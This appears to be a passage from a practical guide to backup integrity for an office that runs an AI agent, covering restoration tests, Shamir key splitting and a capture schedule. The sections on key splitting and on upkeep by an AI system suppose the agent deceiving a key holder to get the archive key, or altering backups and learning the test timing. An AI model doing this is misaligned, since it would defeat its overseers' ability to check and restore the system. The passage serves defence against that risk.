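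Published failure rates are weak evidence of how common this is. The backup vendor Veeam announced in 2021 that 58% of recoveries fail, but the figure came from a survey of IT managers. The office can measure its own rate, but it needs many restorations to do so. After 20 successful restorations and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row.

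A useful test restores a working system. Someone other than the usual administrator takes a randomly chosen copy and starts it on a spare computer, using only the written instructions. They compare its hashes with the recorded ones, then run a few known tasks. This also reveals a missing password or a step that only one person knew. The tester should use a duplicate so the test doesn't expose the last good copy.

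Equipment and formats disappear as well. In 1986 the BBC recorded a survey of British life on special laser discs, and by the early 2000s few working players remained. A stored model could become unreadable in the same way, because its weights are useless without software to read them and hardware to run it. The office should keep the loading program, its source code and a description of the file format beside the weights. It also has to copy everything to new disks every few years and check the hashes after each move.

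### Splitting a key among several people

If only one person has the key to the encrypted copies, a resignation or a fire can make the whole archive unreadable. Giving the complete key to five people reduces that risk, but an AI agent then has to deceive only one of them to get it.

*Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key so that any three of the five can recover it. Treat the key as a number $K$, choose random numbers $a$ and $b$, and define

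$$f(x) = K + ax + bx^2,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number. The five holders get $f(1)$ to $f(5)$. Any three values determine the curve and therefore $K$, while two values leave every possible $K$ equally likely.

In a toy example with the prime 97, let $K = 42$, $a = 17$ and $b = 5$. The shares are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. The first three holders compute

$$3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 192 - 288 + 41 = -55,$$

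and adding 97 gives 42.

A high threshold makes theft harder but raises the risk of losing access. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research couldn't decrypt the result of its election because it needed all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his. It reran the election, requiring only two of the three keys.

Shares also disappear gradually. Suppose each of the five holders has a 10% chance per year of leaving or losing their share. If nobody checks for three years, there is a 13% chance that fewer than three shares remain and the key is lost. If the office checks every year and replaces missing shares, the risk over three years falls to about 2.5%.

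When a holder leaves, the others recover the key on a machine that the agent can't reach, choose new values for $a$ and $b$, and issue new shares. They have to destroy the old shares, because three of them would still reveal the key. If the departing holder may have seen the key, the office has to re-encrypt the archive with a new key.

### Upkeep by an AI system

Most of this work is dull, so the office may want its AI agent to do it. The agent would then have access to every anchor and would know which copies people test and when. If the agent came under suspicion, every anchor it had captured or could alter would be doubtful under the conservative rule of counting from first write access. After three years of this arrangement, the office could have no trusted reference less than three years old.

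The agent can safely send reminders of expiry dates if people also keep their own calendar. It can also suggest explanations for the differences between two anchors, but the reviewer has to read the actual differences in the output of a program that the agent can't change. The administrator can occasionally test the reviewers by planting a harmless but unauthorized change. These tests also give the office a measured error rate to replace the invented 1%.

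### A schedule for the office

Suppose the office has an administrator, a colleague who can review files, a director and an outside law firm. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for an organization of this size, not an established standard:

| What the office captures | When | Who approves it | When the office tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor: full copies of the system and all agent files | Once, before the agent gets any access | Administrator and colleague, after a full review | Yearly comparison with the present system |
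| Weights and the software that loads them | At installation and each replacement | Administrator, after checking the publisher's signature | Monthly hash check and a yearly restoration |
| Instructions, settings and task schedule | After each approved edit | Administrator and colleague | Comparison before every session and a restoration each quarter |
| Agent memory | New version with every note and an anchor every week | Administrator, after reading the week's notes | Monthly restoration of a random version |
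| Operating system and programs | Monthly, after security updates | Administrator and colleague | Quarterly restoration of an old image, including all later updates |
| Firmware version and Secure Boot keys | After each firmware update | Administrator | Check against lists of bad keys every six months |
| Timestamps for all anchors | Weekly, with renewal when a method starts to weaken | Administrator, with a copy of the hash to the law firm | Yearly check by the law firm |
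| Shares of the archive key | At the start and whenever a holder changes | Director | Every six months, when each holder shows that the share is readable |

The office also captures an extra anchor before giving the agent any new permission. If a test restoration fails, nobody deletes an older copy until the administrator has found the cause and repeated the test successfully. When the administrator is away, the office postpones the weekly memory anchor until he returns, because a late anchor does less harm than an unreviewed one.

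The director adds two dates for 2027 to the paper calendar. By the end of April, the administrator stores the necessary Microsoft update beside every older Windows image. In the last week of June, after both Windows Update certificates have expired, the colleague restores one of those images on the spare computer, installs the update and checks that the computer can connect to Windows Update.
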